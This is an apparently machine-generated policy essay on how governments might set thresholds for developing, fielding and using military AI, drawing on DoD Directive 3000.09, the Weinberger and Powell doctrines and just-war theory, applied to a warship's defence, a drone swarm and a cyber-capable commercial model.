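# Criteria for government thresholds on training or deploying military-capable AI systems

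## What a government decides when it authorises military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, plan operations and steer drones, and in some weapons to find a target and fire at it. Military-capable AI, in the broad sense, is any AI system that can do militarily significant work, whether or not it was built for that. The term covers both a missile-defence gun and a commercial chatbot that is good at finding flaws in software. Governments have to decide on what terms such systems may be trained or deployed. One such term is a threshold, which is a stated condition that must hold, or a stated level that a system must not exceed, before a government authorises the next step.

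Much of the disagreement about where to set thresholds arises because people are thinking of different systems, or of the same system at different stages of its life cycle. The public debate relies on American examples because United States policy is the best documented, but any state that wants these systems faces the same decisions.

### Training, deployment and use

Decisions to authorise military AI arise at three stages. The first is development, which for machine learning systems includes training, the computation that gives a model its abilities. The second is deployment, which militaries call fielding, when a system is made available for real operations and not only for tests and exercises. The third is use in a particular operation, with its own opponent and location.

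Different people decide whether to develop, field and use an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, unless an exemption covers it, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the department's head of research for development and its head of acquisition for fielding. Commanders in the field decide on the weapon's use and must follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the terms of its approval. Political leaders decide whether to fight at all.

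A legislature can shape what a military fields through decisions about money and organisation, without ruling on individual weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create such a command on his own authority but must notify Congress within 60 days, the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers Hegseth described may require legislation.

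Commercial models fit this scheme badly. A company decides to train one, usually with no military purpose, and the state often gets involved afterwards. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes how an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models, but the framework is voluntary.

A condition that works at one stage can be useless at another. Before development, officials can ask for a plan but not for realistic test results, because there is nothing yet to test. During development, nobody can say what political purpose a drone will serve, since it may be used in a war that nobody foresees. Approval at fielding can become outdated. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*,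 describe brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data. They add that even a weapon trained on many landscapes may underperform in the tropics if its makers validated it only in temperate Europe. Its approval would therefore not assure a commander that it works in the tropics. Rules about use come too late for dangers that arise as soon as a system exists, such as theft, because a thief who copies a model is not bound by its owner's rules of engagement.

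Governments can also loosen one stage and leave the others alone. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told his department to field weapons that shoot down drones faster, and to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he did not change the rules on operating those weapons. He reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The faster process will probably shift more of the burden of judgement onto commanders, who will receive equipment sooner and with less paperwork behind it.

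### Weapons, advisers and general-purpose models

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example, Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds enemy radars and dives into them, dates from around 1990. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised if a person can step in and stop it, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

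Which of these labels applies to a weapon depends on its operators' orders as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change of orders could turn the same aircraft from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and an inspector could not detect the change by looking at the hardware.

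It is unclear how much autonomy anyone has used in combat, so claims that full autonomy has or has not been reached deserve some caution for now. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest. It later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

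Decision-support systems are programs that propose targets, plans or assessments for a person to act on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; developers now train them on data. MetaConstellation, a current example from the software company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts, picks out vehicles and structures, and alerts analysts when conditions they have set are met. A person still formally makes the decision, but the worry is that they may stop exercising real judgement, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias.

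Wood and colleagues argue that debates about "AI" in general go wrong because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Automation bias is a serious concern for a program that recommends bombing targets, but much less so for an interceptor that must fire before anyone could weigh a recommendation. The CSIS analysts accept that the types differ but dispute where the boundary lies. They argue that software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike is selecting and engaging targets, so it should count as an autonomous weapon even if it runs only on a server. That seems right where no person acts between the program's output and the strike. Where someone does, the program is still decision support, and the main question is how effective a check that person's approval provides.

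General-purpose models are trained for many tasks, some of which may be military. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, and has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its own AI platform. Knowing that a general-purpose model has been approved is little help in predicting what people will do with it. A survey of military systems by Simmons-Edler and colleagues lists command, targeting and summarising reports as uses of Defense Llama, a Scale AI product.

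### Four kinds of criterion

Proposed thresholds measure different things, and much depends on which.

Some criteria concern what a system can do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose enhanced oversight for a military system if it cannot function without a kind of machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, and if that machine learning contributes, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force. The system would qualify even if a human supervised it. For general-purpose models, a capability criterion might be the ability to break into a defended network. Compute thresholds, which measure the computation used in training, are a rough substitute when nobody has yet measured a model's capabilities.

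Other criteria concern how reliably the system performs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It defines robustness separately, as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those the system wasn't intended for. A targeting model that works well in forests but misidentifies vehicles in the desert could be reliable without being robust. The source of the evidence also matters. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two officials in charge of the Pentagon's new autonomy programme wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems expand. Combat is the most realistic test, but its results arrive only after the first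 units have risked their lives relying on the system.

A criterion can instead assess the political objective a system serves rather than the system itself. The best-known source for this approach is the Weinberger tests, six conditions that a US defence secretary set out in 1984 for committing combat forces. Under such a criterion, even a perfectly accurate weapon would fail if the government could not say what the operation was meant to achieve.

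Finally, a government decides what resources a system will have, including money, trained operators, testers and time. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, as ExecutiveGov summarises it, delivering a system is a success only if operators have the people, policies, permissions and training to use it lawfully and safely. Budgets are a poor guide to whether they do. According to CSIS figures, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. If Congress grants it, funding will be about 240 times as large, and no office can add experienced testers at that rate.

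### Conditions that permit and levels that restrain

A government can use the same measurement as a condition for fielding a system or as a reason to suspend one already in use. Suppose a test measures how often a targeting program mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. A ministry could refuse to field the program until its sponsor proves that the error rate is below some figure, or it could field the program now and suspend it if somebody finds that the rate has risen above that figure.

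If the test is good and someone runs it, the two rules may give much the same result, but they differ when evidence is missing. A rule that permits use only once a condition is met keeps an untested program out of service, which delays some useful defences. A rule that restricts use only once a set level is reached leaves the program in service, so anyone who relies on it needs confidence that tests will detect in time that the program has reached that level.

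Real rules combine triggers for review with conditions for approval. Lawfare points out that Directive 3000.09 bans no weapons, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does. The directive requires an extra review for weapons with a certain degree of autonomy, and those weapons must meet conditions to pass. Officials can also shift the burden of proof onto whoever refuses a request, without changing the standard for approval. Under the counter-drone memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and approvers are to issue interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk.

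### A ship, a swarm and a model

Three cases differ enough to show what any proposed threshold would do in practice.

A crewed warship comes under attack from missiles and drones. Its defensive system tracks them by radar, ranks them by threat and fires within seconds. The captain has already switched on its automatic mode, and an operator is watching and can stop it. The intended targets are uncrewed, but a friendly aircraft could stray into range. The legal category of such a system is not obvious. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons meet several official definitions of autonomy depending on their mode, and cites a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells.

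The swarm example adapts a scenario from Just Security. A brigade launches armed drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Just Security leaves open whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. In this version, they may. They search an assigned area, classify what they find, divide the targets among themselves and attack without further human approval. There are people in the tanks, civilians may be nearby, and no incoming missile forces a quick decision.

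In the third case, a company trains a general-purpose model for programming and office work. Nobody had ordered a weapon, but the company's testers discover that the model can find an unknown flaw in a network's software, write the code to exploit it and move through the network without human guidance. The government might now regulate the model, buy it or be attacked with it.

| Case | Training or development | Deployment | Use |
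|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence | Whether to build an automatic firing mode | Whether to install it across the fleet | Whether the captain switches it on in these waters |
| Offensive swarm | Whether to develop software that picks its own targets | Whether to issue it to brigades | Whether to launch it over this area today |
| Model with cyber abilities | Whether the company may train it, or train it further | Whether to release it, or put it on military networks | Whether to direct it at a particular adversary's systems |

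### Where the positions part

Some writers would apply tests from doctrines on the use of force, asking first about objectives and costs. Defence ministries mostly prefer to review weapons case by case. The current White House has told US national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", within the law. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and campaigners against these weapons want prohibitions that no official can waive. Others, concerned with general-purpose models, propose capability thresholds. A few people have begun to write conditions for a state programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks.

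Much of their disagreement is about whether testing and resources are good enough to apply a threshold at all. Case-by-case review requires testers who can tell a sound system from an unsound one. The CSIS analysts, who favour moving quickly, answer that evidence comes from experience and that the United States cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating.

They also disagree about whether governments will go to war more readily if fighting takes fewer resources and puts fewer of their soldiers at risk. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to recover its two crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. Drones in Ukraine have also let commanders strike remotely with less risk to pilots, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in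 The Straits Times. The lower risk is plainly good for soldiers, but the prospect of losing them may be part of what makes a government hesitate to start a war.

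## Tests borrowed from doctrines on the use of force

Fear of losing soldiers restrains a government only while its soldiers are in danger. Statesmen and lawyers have tried to make political restraint more reliable by writing down conditions that leaders should meet before ordering anyone to fight. One approach to military AI would adopt those conditions, requiring a government to justify a system politically as well as technically before authorising it.

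The case for this approach is that testers can measure how often a drone hits the wrong vehicle, but not whether hitting the right one serves any purpose or whether the country will accept the consequences. Elected leaders have to answer for those judgements. The just-war scholar James Turner Johnson made a further argument in Sabrosky and Sloane's *The Recourse to War* (1989), a US Army War College volume. He complained that restrictions on particular weapons mislead people into thinking they have made war less destructive, because an army can do as much damage by using permitted weapons without restraint. If he is right, a state could regulate autonomous drones strictly and still fight a pointless war with ordinary artillery.

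### Six tests after Vietnam and Beirut

The best-known tests come from Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense. In *The Uses of Military Power*, a speech to the National Press Club in Washington, Weinberger (1984) proposed six tests for committing American combat forces abroad.

Two failures led to Weinberger's tests for using force. In Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine* (2014), 58,178 Americans died in a war that political leaders ran from Washington under heavy restrictions, for fear of drawing in China or the Soviet Union. Weinberger complained that the country had in effect asked its troops "not to win, but just to be there". In 1982, Reagan sent 1,200 marines to Beirut airport as peacekeepers during a civil war. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against it, and afterwards pointed out that the marines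 had no defined objective beyond being present. A truck bomb at their barracks killed 241 Americans in October 1983.

Weinberger's tests, in his order, are these:

1. The particular engagement must be vital to the national interest of the United States or its allies.
2. The government must intend to win, and must commit the forces and resources needed to achieve its objectives or commit none.
3. It must have clearly defined political and military objectives, and know precisely how its forces can accomplish them.
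4. It must continually reassess the relationship between those objectives and the forces it has committed, and adjust the forces if necessary.
5. It must have "some reasonable assurance" of support from the public and from Congress.
6. Committing forces to combat must be a last resort.

Short summaries of Weinberger's tests tend to leave out some of their content. The test of intending to win allowed for limited force. Weinberger said that a government should not hesitate to send a small force where one would be enough, and he thought that one might have stopped Hitler in the Rhineland. Under the reassessment test, leaders had to review troop numbers and also keep asking whether the conflict was still in the national interest, and leave if it was not. He gave the last-resort test a single sentence and did not explain how a government would know that it had reached that point.

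The speech had no legal force, but it remained influential. Reagan later listed principles that closely paraphrased it, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 1991 Gulf War fully met the speech's conditions. Official opinion had changed considerably by 2010, when Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that military force could be "potentially the best, first option" when combined with other instruments.

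### Powell's questions

Colin Powell had been Weinberger's military assistant and had read the speech in draft. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he set out his own questions in the Foreign Affairs article *U.S. Forces* (Powell, 1992). Some repeat Weinberger's tests on objectives and on exhausting non-violent means. Powell also asked whether force would achieve the objective and at what cost, whether anyone had analysed the gains and risks, and how the situation might develop once force had altered it.

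Powell's example was the decision not to march on Baghdad after driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991. He asked what purpose capturing Saddam Hussein would have served, even if that had been the objective and the army had achieved it. He also asked whether the capture would have been worth many more casualties and a years-long occupation. An operation can therefore have a clear, achievable objective and still fail his test because of what comes afterwards.

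Many people know a longer list of eight Powell questions. The version from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, includes whether there is "a plausible exit strategy to avoid endless entanglement". We Are The Mighty, a website on military life, adds a question about "genuine broad international support" and dates the list to 1992. The questions Powell published in Foreign Affairs that year mention neither, although his question about later developments covers much of what people mean by an exit strategy.

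We Are The Mighty treats each of Powell's questions as a veto, so a single "no" rules out committing forces. Powell himself thought fixed rules for going to war were dangerous, because an enemy could learn too much from them about a country's intentions and they might not suit the crisis that actually arrives. He compared them to a plan always to take the lift out of a burning building. A threshold is a fixed rule of this sort, so a ministry that wanted to follow Powell would require written answers to his questions without setting a pass mark in advance.

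### The Caroline, the Charter and the just war

Older rules on resorting to force concern law and morality more than prudence. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, US secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers still cite the exchange for the requirements that self-defence be necessary and proportionate.

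Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States disagree about whether those words allow them to strike first when an attack is imminent. Johnson thought the Charter permits less than morality does on this point, and defended Israel's first strike in 1967 as genuinely pre-emptive.

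The just-war tradition, which grew out of religious, legal and military thought in the West, has a longer list of criteria than Weinberger's. Johnson matched Weinberger's tests to them almost one for one. Vital interest corresponds to just cause, the intention to win to a reasonable hope of success, and defined objectives to right intention. Matching forces to objectives is a form of proportionality, and public support gives a democracy right authority. Last resort appears in both lists. The tradition also requires that war aim at peace, a requirement Johnson found implicit in Weinberger's speech.

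Two of his comments bear directly on AI. He observed that Weinberger's tests concern the decision to fight and hardly cover conduct during the fighting, so a government could satisfy all six and still field a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. He also argued that last resort is a logical requirement rather than a chronological one, so a government need not try every alternative first if it can show that the alternatives have no prospect of success.

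### What writers on AI have borrowed

Few writers appear to have applied Weinberger's or Powell's tests to AI. Writing on when to use autonomous weapons mostly relies on other criteria. Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in Pentagon policy on the employment of lethal autonomous weapons and proposes a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability to fill it. Under this framework, people shape the limits of each mission, and operators answer for the missions they authorise. Deveraux applies the framework to three long-standing military tasks, which are attacking critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to an enemy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) offered seven principles for using autonomous functions in armed conflict, intended to complement Directive 3000.09 and to preserve human judgement and responsibility over the use of force.

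Both proposals concern how to fight with a weapon, but work on building weapons draws more directly on the just-war tradition. BABL AI's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), written with the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, extends moral scrutiny to the period before any war. It recommends that states adapt their testing to reduce risk while a weapon is still in development. It also recommends confidence-building measures specific to AI weapons and careful language about preparing for war. These are meant to ease the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look to its rival like preparations to attack.

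Weinberger and Powell were writing about when to use military force, not whether to authorise a technology. Applying their tests to AI is therefore an extrapolation, and it works better for some tests than for others.

### The tests at each stage

The table turns each of Weinberger's tests into a question that a sponsor, the official or unit asking for authorisation, would have to answer.

| Test | Training or development | Deployment | Use |
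|---|---|---|---|
| Vital interest | Which threat to the country would the system meet? | Which missions matter enough to justify it? | Is this engagement vital? |
| Sufficient forces, with intent to win | Is there money to finish, test and guard it? | Do units have trained operators and a fallback? | If the system fails, will the government commit what success requires? |
| Defined objectives | What task should it perform, and within what limits? | What may units use it for? | What political result should follow, and how? |
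| Reassessment | Which finding would halt the work? | Which changes would reopen the approval? | What would end the operation? |
| Public and legislative support | Do legislators know what they are funding? | Have they seen the conditions of use? | Do they back this conflict? |
| Last resort | Would a less dangerous system do? | Would existing forces do? | Would other means fail? |

The vital-interest test works poorly for training. Almost any capability could be vital in some future war, so almost any project could pass. Even for decisions about troops, the military scholar Jeffrey Record objected in 2000 that nobody agrees on what counts as a vital interest, and Johnson warned that the term was elastic. At the training stage, a government can reasonably ask a project's sponsor only to name a threat and explain why it is serious. The test is more useful at fielding, since officials can,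 for example, approve a weapon for defending bases and require a new decision before anyone uses it for raids. Weinberger's wording, which refers to "the particular engagement or occasion", fits only the last stage.

The test of sufficient forces applies to AI better than one might expect. Weinberger said that the marines in Beirut had carried arms only for their own defence, and that when conditions worsened the government had to equip them for combat or withdraw them. His general rule was never to give a combat mission to a force configured for peacekeeping. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to approve a general-purpose model for summarising reports and then, under pressure, let officers use it to choose targets. The test may also call for more spending. By Weinberger's logic, a ministry that won't pay for people to test and maintain its drones should not buy the drones.

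In an operation, sufficiency means being ready for the system to fail. A government may choose drones because it is unwilling to send anything else. If jamming brings down the drones, it must either give up or send the troops it wanted to keep out. Powell was scathing about experts who recommend "a little surgical bombing" and then, when it doesn't work, a little more. Uncrewed weapons make that habit easier to fall into, because each extra step is small. Weinberger's answer would be to decide before the first launch whether the objective is worth the losses and further force it might require, and not to launch if it isn't.

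The sponsor of an AI system must define its objective specifically enough that a test could show the system failing to meet it. "Slowing an armoured advance across this border until reinforcements arrive" can be checked in an exercise, and it helps the army estimate how many drones it needs and what they must be able to recognise. "Deterrence" and "keeping our technological lead" are too vague to test and would justify almost any purchase. Once fighting starts, the military task must also serve a political aim. Software that proposes targets makes this easy to forget, because it can produce a long list of things to destroy whether or not anyone has worked out what destroying them would achieve.

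Reassessment probably matters more for AI than it did for troops. Weinberger assumed that conditions and objectives would change during a conflict, but an AI system can change too. A developer may retrain the model, or an opponent may learn to deceive it, and either could invalidate the evidence behind an approval. A written authorisation could require reassessment after either event, a move to a new climate, or a rise in the error rate, and name the official who must then confirm or suspend the authorisation. If a drone loses contact with its operators after launch, nobody can reassess its mission, so the commander has to limit where and how long it may search before launching it.

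Weinberger wanted assurance of public support before forces were committed, and candour about the threat. Both are hard to secure with AI, because a company may train a model without consulting any legislature and a ministry may classify what it does with the model afterwards. A budget vote is some evidence of support for a programme, but little evidence of support for a war. American law has a more specific check in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation to end the action within 60 days unless Congress extends the period. Lawyers can dispute whether launching uncrewed weapons from a distant base counts as sending forces into hostilities, so a state has good reason to settle the point in advance.

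Under Johnson's logical reading, part of the last-resort test can apply to a system that engineers build years before a crisis, even though nothing built so early can come last in time. Before development, officials can ask whether a less dangerous system would do the same job, such as one that needs a person's approval for each target. They can ask again before fielding, using test results. In a crisis, leaders must judge whether anything short of force could still succeed, and their answer may depend on what they have already built. If two rivals have both automated their responses, each may have helped create a situation that leaves it "no moment for deliberation." The necessity would then be real, but a government could have avoided it when deciding whether to build the system.

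Powell's questions about consequences and exit are useful at every stage. A developer can delete its own copy of a model but not a stolen one. An army that relies on targeting software may no longer have enough staff to plan without it, so before a system is fielded, its sponsor should have to show that units can still fight with it switched off. After a strike, the state has to deal with the other side's response, even if its drone returns safely.

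### Shultz and the charge of paralysis

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, was the tests' most important critic, and he had set out his view before Weinberger gave the speech. In *Power and Diplomacy in the 1980s* (April 1984), he rejected the view that the United States could do little about the complicated forces at work in the world, calling it "a counsel of helplessness". In October he called for military action against terrorists, including pre-emptive strikes, and warned that the country might become "the Hamlet of nations", too uncertain to act (*George Shultz Vs. "Hamlet"*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010). In December he replied to the six tests without naming Weinberger, saying that there was "no such thing as guaranteed public support in advance". In his memoirs he called the doctrine "a complete abdication of the duties of leadership".

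He worried that diplomacy would fail without a believable threat behind it. If an adversary knows that a government must meet six conditions before using force, it can keep each provocation too small to meet them. He also thought that a president who used force rightly would win support afterwards, and cited the 1983 invasion of Grenada. AI leaves even less time to apply such conditions. An attack through computer networks may be over before a cabinet can meet, and a state that had to debate its vital interests before each response would lose.

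The two men were closer than their quarrel suggested. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that at a Senate hearing early that year, both called military intervention a "last resort" and wanted a consensus to support it. More practically, a government can hold the debate before a crisis. It can decide in peacetime that a network's defences may automatically cut off an intruder, but that striking back at the intruder's own systems requires a minister's approval. A standing order may still not suit the emergency that arises, as Powell's burning building illustrates, which is a reason to keep automatic permissions narrow and limit them to defence.

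This reply does not fully answer Shultz's objection about coercive diplomacy, where an adversary's uncertainty is part of the threat. But even there, the tests would do less harm than he feared if leaders applied the strictest of them only to use. Johnson read Weinberger as recognising that a state can sometimes gain more by keeping a force ready than by fighting with it. A drone fleet that a government has built and fielded can deter an attack while the decision to use it remains subject to all six tests. Shultz's objection is therefore strongest against requiring proof of last resort before development, since a state that waited for a crisis before it started building would have no threat to make.

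### Preparation and force

Another objection is that training a model is preparation for fighting, not fighting itself. Weinberger seems to support this objection. He wanted strong defences in peacetime, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's remark that nobody can foresee the extent and variety of national emergencies. If threats are unforeseeable, a defence minister has good reason to build capabilities without knowing what they will be used for.

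BABL AI gives the best available reply, which is that preparation itself has effects. A rival that sees a state building AI weapons may build its own, leaving both less secure before either has used force. AI models also pose dangers before any war that tanks do not. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and a model trained for one purpose may turn out to be good at another.

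The reply shows that training needs some test, but not that it needs Weinberger's whole list. His last-resort test makes no sense for a training run, because it concerns entering combat after everything else has failed. Three other questions do make sense, and a sponsor can answer them before training starts: what the model is for, whether there is enough money to test and guard it, and which discovery would stop the work. A reasonable version of the doctrine would apply those three before training and keep the full vital-interest and last-resort tests for decisions to use force.

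### When no soldiers are at risk

The most fundamental objection is that the reason for the tests may not apply to uncrewed attacks. Weinberger said he had phrased the tests so cautiously because, when a country asks its forces to risk their lives, caution "is not only prudent, it is morally required". That risk to soldiers may have been the reason for the tests, and an uncrewed attack does not expose anyone on the attacking side to it.

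Officials have long been willing to treat remote strikes as something less than war. In February 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said of planned air strikes on Iraq: "We are talking about using military force, but we are not talking about war." In 2013 the Obama administration planned to punish Syria for a chemical attack with cruise missiles fired from destroyers, without using ground forces. Secretary of State John Kerry called it "an unbelievably small, limited kind of effort".

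Danger to soldiers was never the only reason for these tests. Weinberger also feared fighting without a purpose and losing the public's trust, and a country can do both with missiles. Powell wanted to confine force to occasions "where the good will outweigh the loss of lives and other costs", and he did not limit the lives to American ones. Just-war proportionality counts everyone's lives. The public may not accept the exemption either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 30 percent of Americans supported the proposed strike on Syria, although it would have put few American troops in danger. A poll about one crisis cannot show how casualties affect support for war in general, but it suggests that people want to know what a strike is for even when their own side is fairly safe.

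The tests can still apply when no soldiers are sent, but they need rewording. They refer to committing "combat forces", and a lawyer could plausibly say that a swarm of drones is equipment. A state that adopted them for AI should write them to cover any use of force, by people or machines, and should count harm to the people attacked as a reason against using it.

### Too vague, or too strict

Critics have also disagreed about whether the tests are too loose or too strict. Former senator J. William Fulbright and the professor Seth Tillman called them "so broad and subjective" that they would hardly have kept the United States out of Vietnam. The writer Max Boot said so few missions satisfy Powell's version that it becomes "a recipe for inaction". Both complaints can be true of the same list, because ministers' judgments about whether a vital interest is at stake and whether alternatives remain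 will depend on whether they want a war.

A government can't solve this problem by rewording the tests, but it can make the answers harder to adjust later. It can require a named official to write down the objective, the expected cost and the triggers for reassessment before the decision, and to show them to legislators, in secret if necessary. The Vietnam War might still have happened under that procedure, but leaders would have found it harder to change the war's purpose without admitting it.

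### The ship, the swarm and the model

The warship under missile attack easily passes the tests at every stage. A system that must fire within seconds can't wait for a person to approve each shot, so officials have a sound reason to develop and field the automatic mode. The attack is already under way, which meets the wording of Article 51 and comes about as close as possible to Webster's "instant, overwhelming" necessity. The captain shouldn't have to consider the national interest before switching the system on, because that was the responsibility of whoever sent the ship. If a government stations the ship in a contested strait merely to show presence, with no objective and no plan for an attack, it repeats the mistake the United States made with the marines in Beirut, however good the ship's defences are. The requirement to reassess still applies on board, because an increase in friendly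 or civilian air traffic would be a reason to leave the automatic mode off.

Whether the brigade may launch the swarm depends mainly on whether a war has already begun. If the tanks belong to an invading army and the government has decided to resist, national leaders have already applied the political tests and the brigade doesn't need to repeat them. It does need to follow the law of war and the limits of the weapon's approval. If the tanks are on their own side of a border and nobody has fired, the launch could start a war, and a brigade commander has no authority to make that choice. The approval at fielding should therefore restrict the swarm to conflicts that political leaders have authorised. It should also limit the area and time of an attack, since the sighting was 20 minutes old at launch and the tanks have since scattered. For sufficiency, the brigade needs another way to stop the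 remaining tanks if half the drones fail to find a target.

The doctrine fits the model with cyber abilities least well. Most of the tests did not apply when the company trained it, because there was no engagement, political objective or use of force. The reassessment test does apply, because the discovery that the model can break into networks should prompt a new decision before anyone trains it further or releases it. If the government then wants the model on its own networks, it can reasonably specify whether the purpose is to defend them or to attack someone else's, and approve one without the other.

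The last-resort test is hardest to apply when the model is used against an adversary. Leaders often choose a cyber operation as an alternative to force, and if it never counts as force, the test never applies. It would be better to judge cyber operations by their effects. Cutting the power to a city's hospitals is much closer to bombing than to spying, and the government should have to justify it as it would a bombing. Powell's question about what happens next is also hard to answer, because the adversary may retaliate against civilian networks that the government doesn't control and can't quickly protect. A minister could answer all of Weinberger's and Powell's questions well and still not know how skilled at breaking into networks a model has to be before a company should not release it.

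## Case-by-case review inside defence ministries

Political tests do not establish whether a weapon works or is lawful, so someone else must decide. Defence ministries reply that they already employ people to do this. If engineers, lawyers and senior officials can examine each weapon on its own evidence, under existing law and policy, a government needs no new threshold for military AI and only has to run its current review process well.

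The best-documented process is that of the US Department of Defense. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, when, and on what evidence. In NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review of it every year. No new version had appeared in public by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the most recent version that outsiders can read, though a newer one may exist. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and has not released the document.

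### Which weapons need senior approval

A sponsor must first determine whether Directive 3000.09 covers the system. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. A drone that carries only cameras is therefore excluded, however autonomous it is, as is a program for breaking into networks.

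The sponsor then asks who selects the targets. If an operator does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The directive excludes a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, from this definition, so a drone told to attack any tank of a certain type is autonomous. Just Security complains that the directive does not make clear how tightly bounded a target group must be, although this exclusion does set a limit.

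Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they engage materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might.

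These weapons still need a legal review, testing and the usual approvals for buying equipment. Under the directive, officials should also record why an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, which is easier to change than its hardware. The directive addresses this by making combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, responsible for keeping an exempt weapon within its exemption unless they obtain approval. In a war, this otherwise sensible rule relies on the person who most wants the extra capability to notice that using it requires permission from Washington.

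### What a sponsor must show

Any other autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval. The table gives the main requirements for each.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
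| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failure and interference | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, and a monitoring regime looks for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
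| Operators | No separate requirement | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

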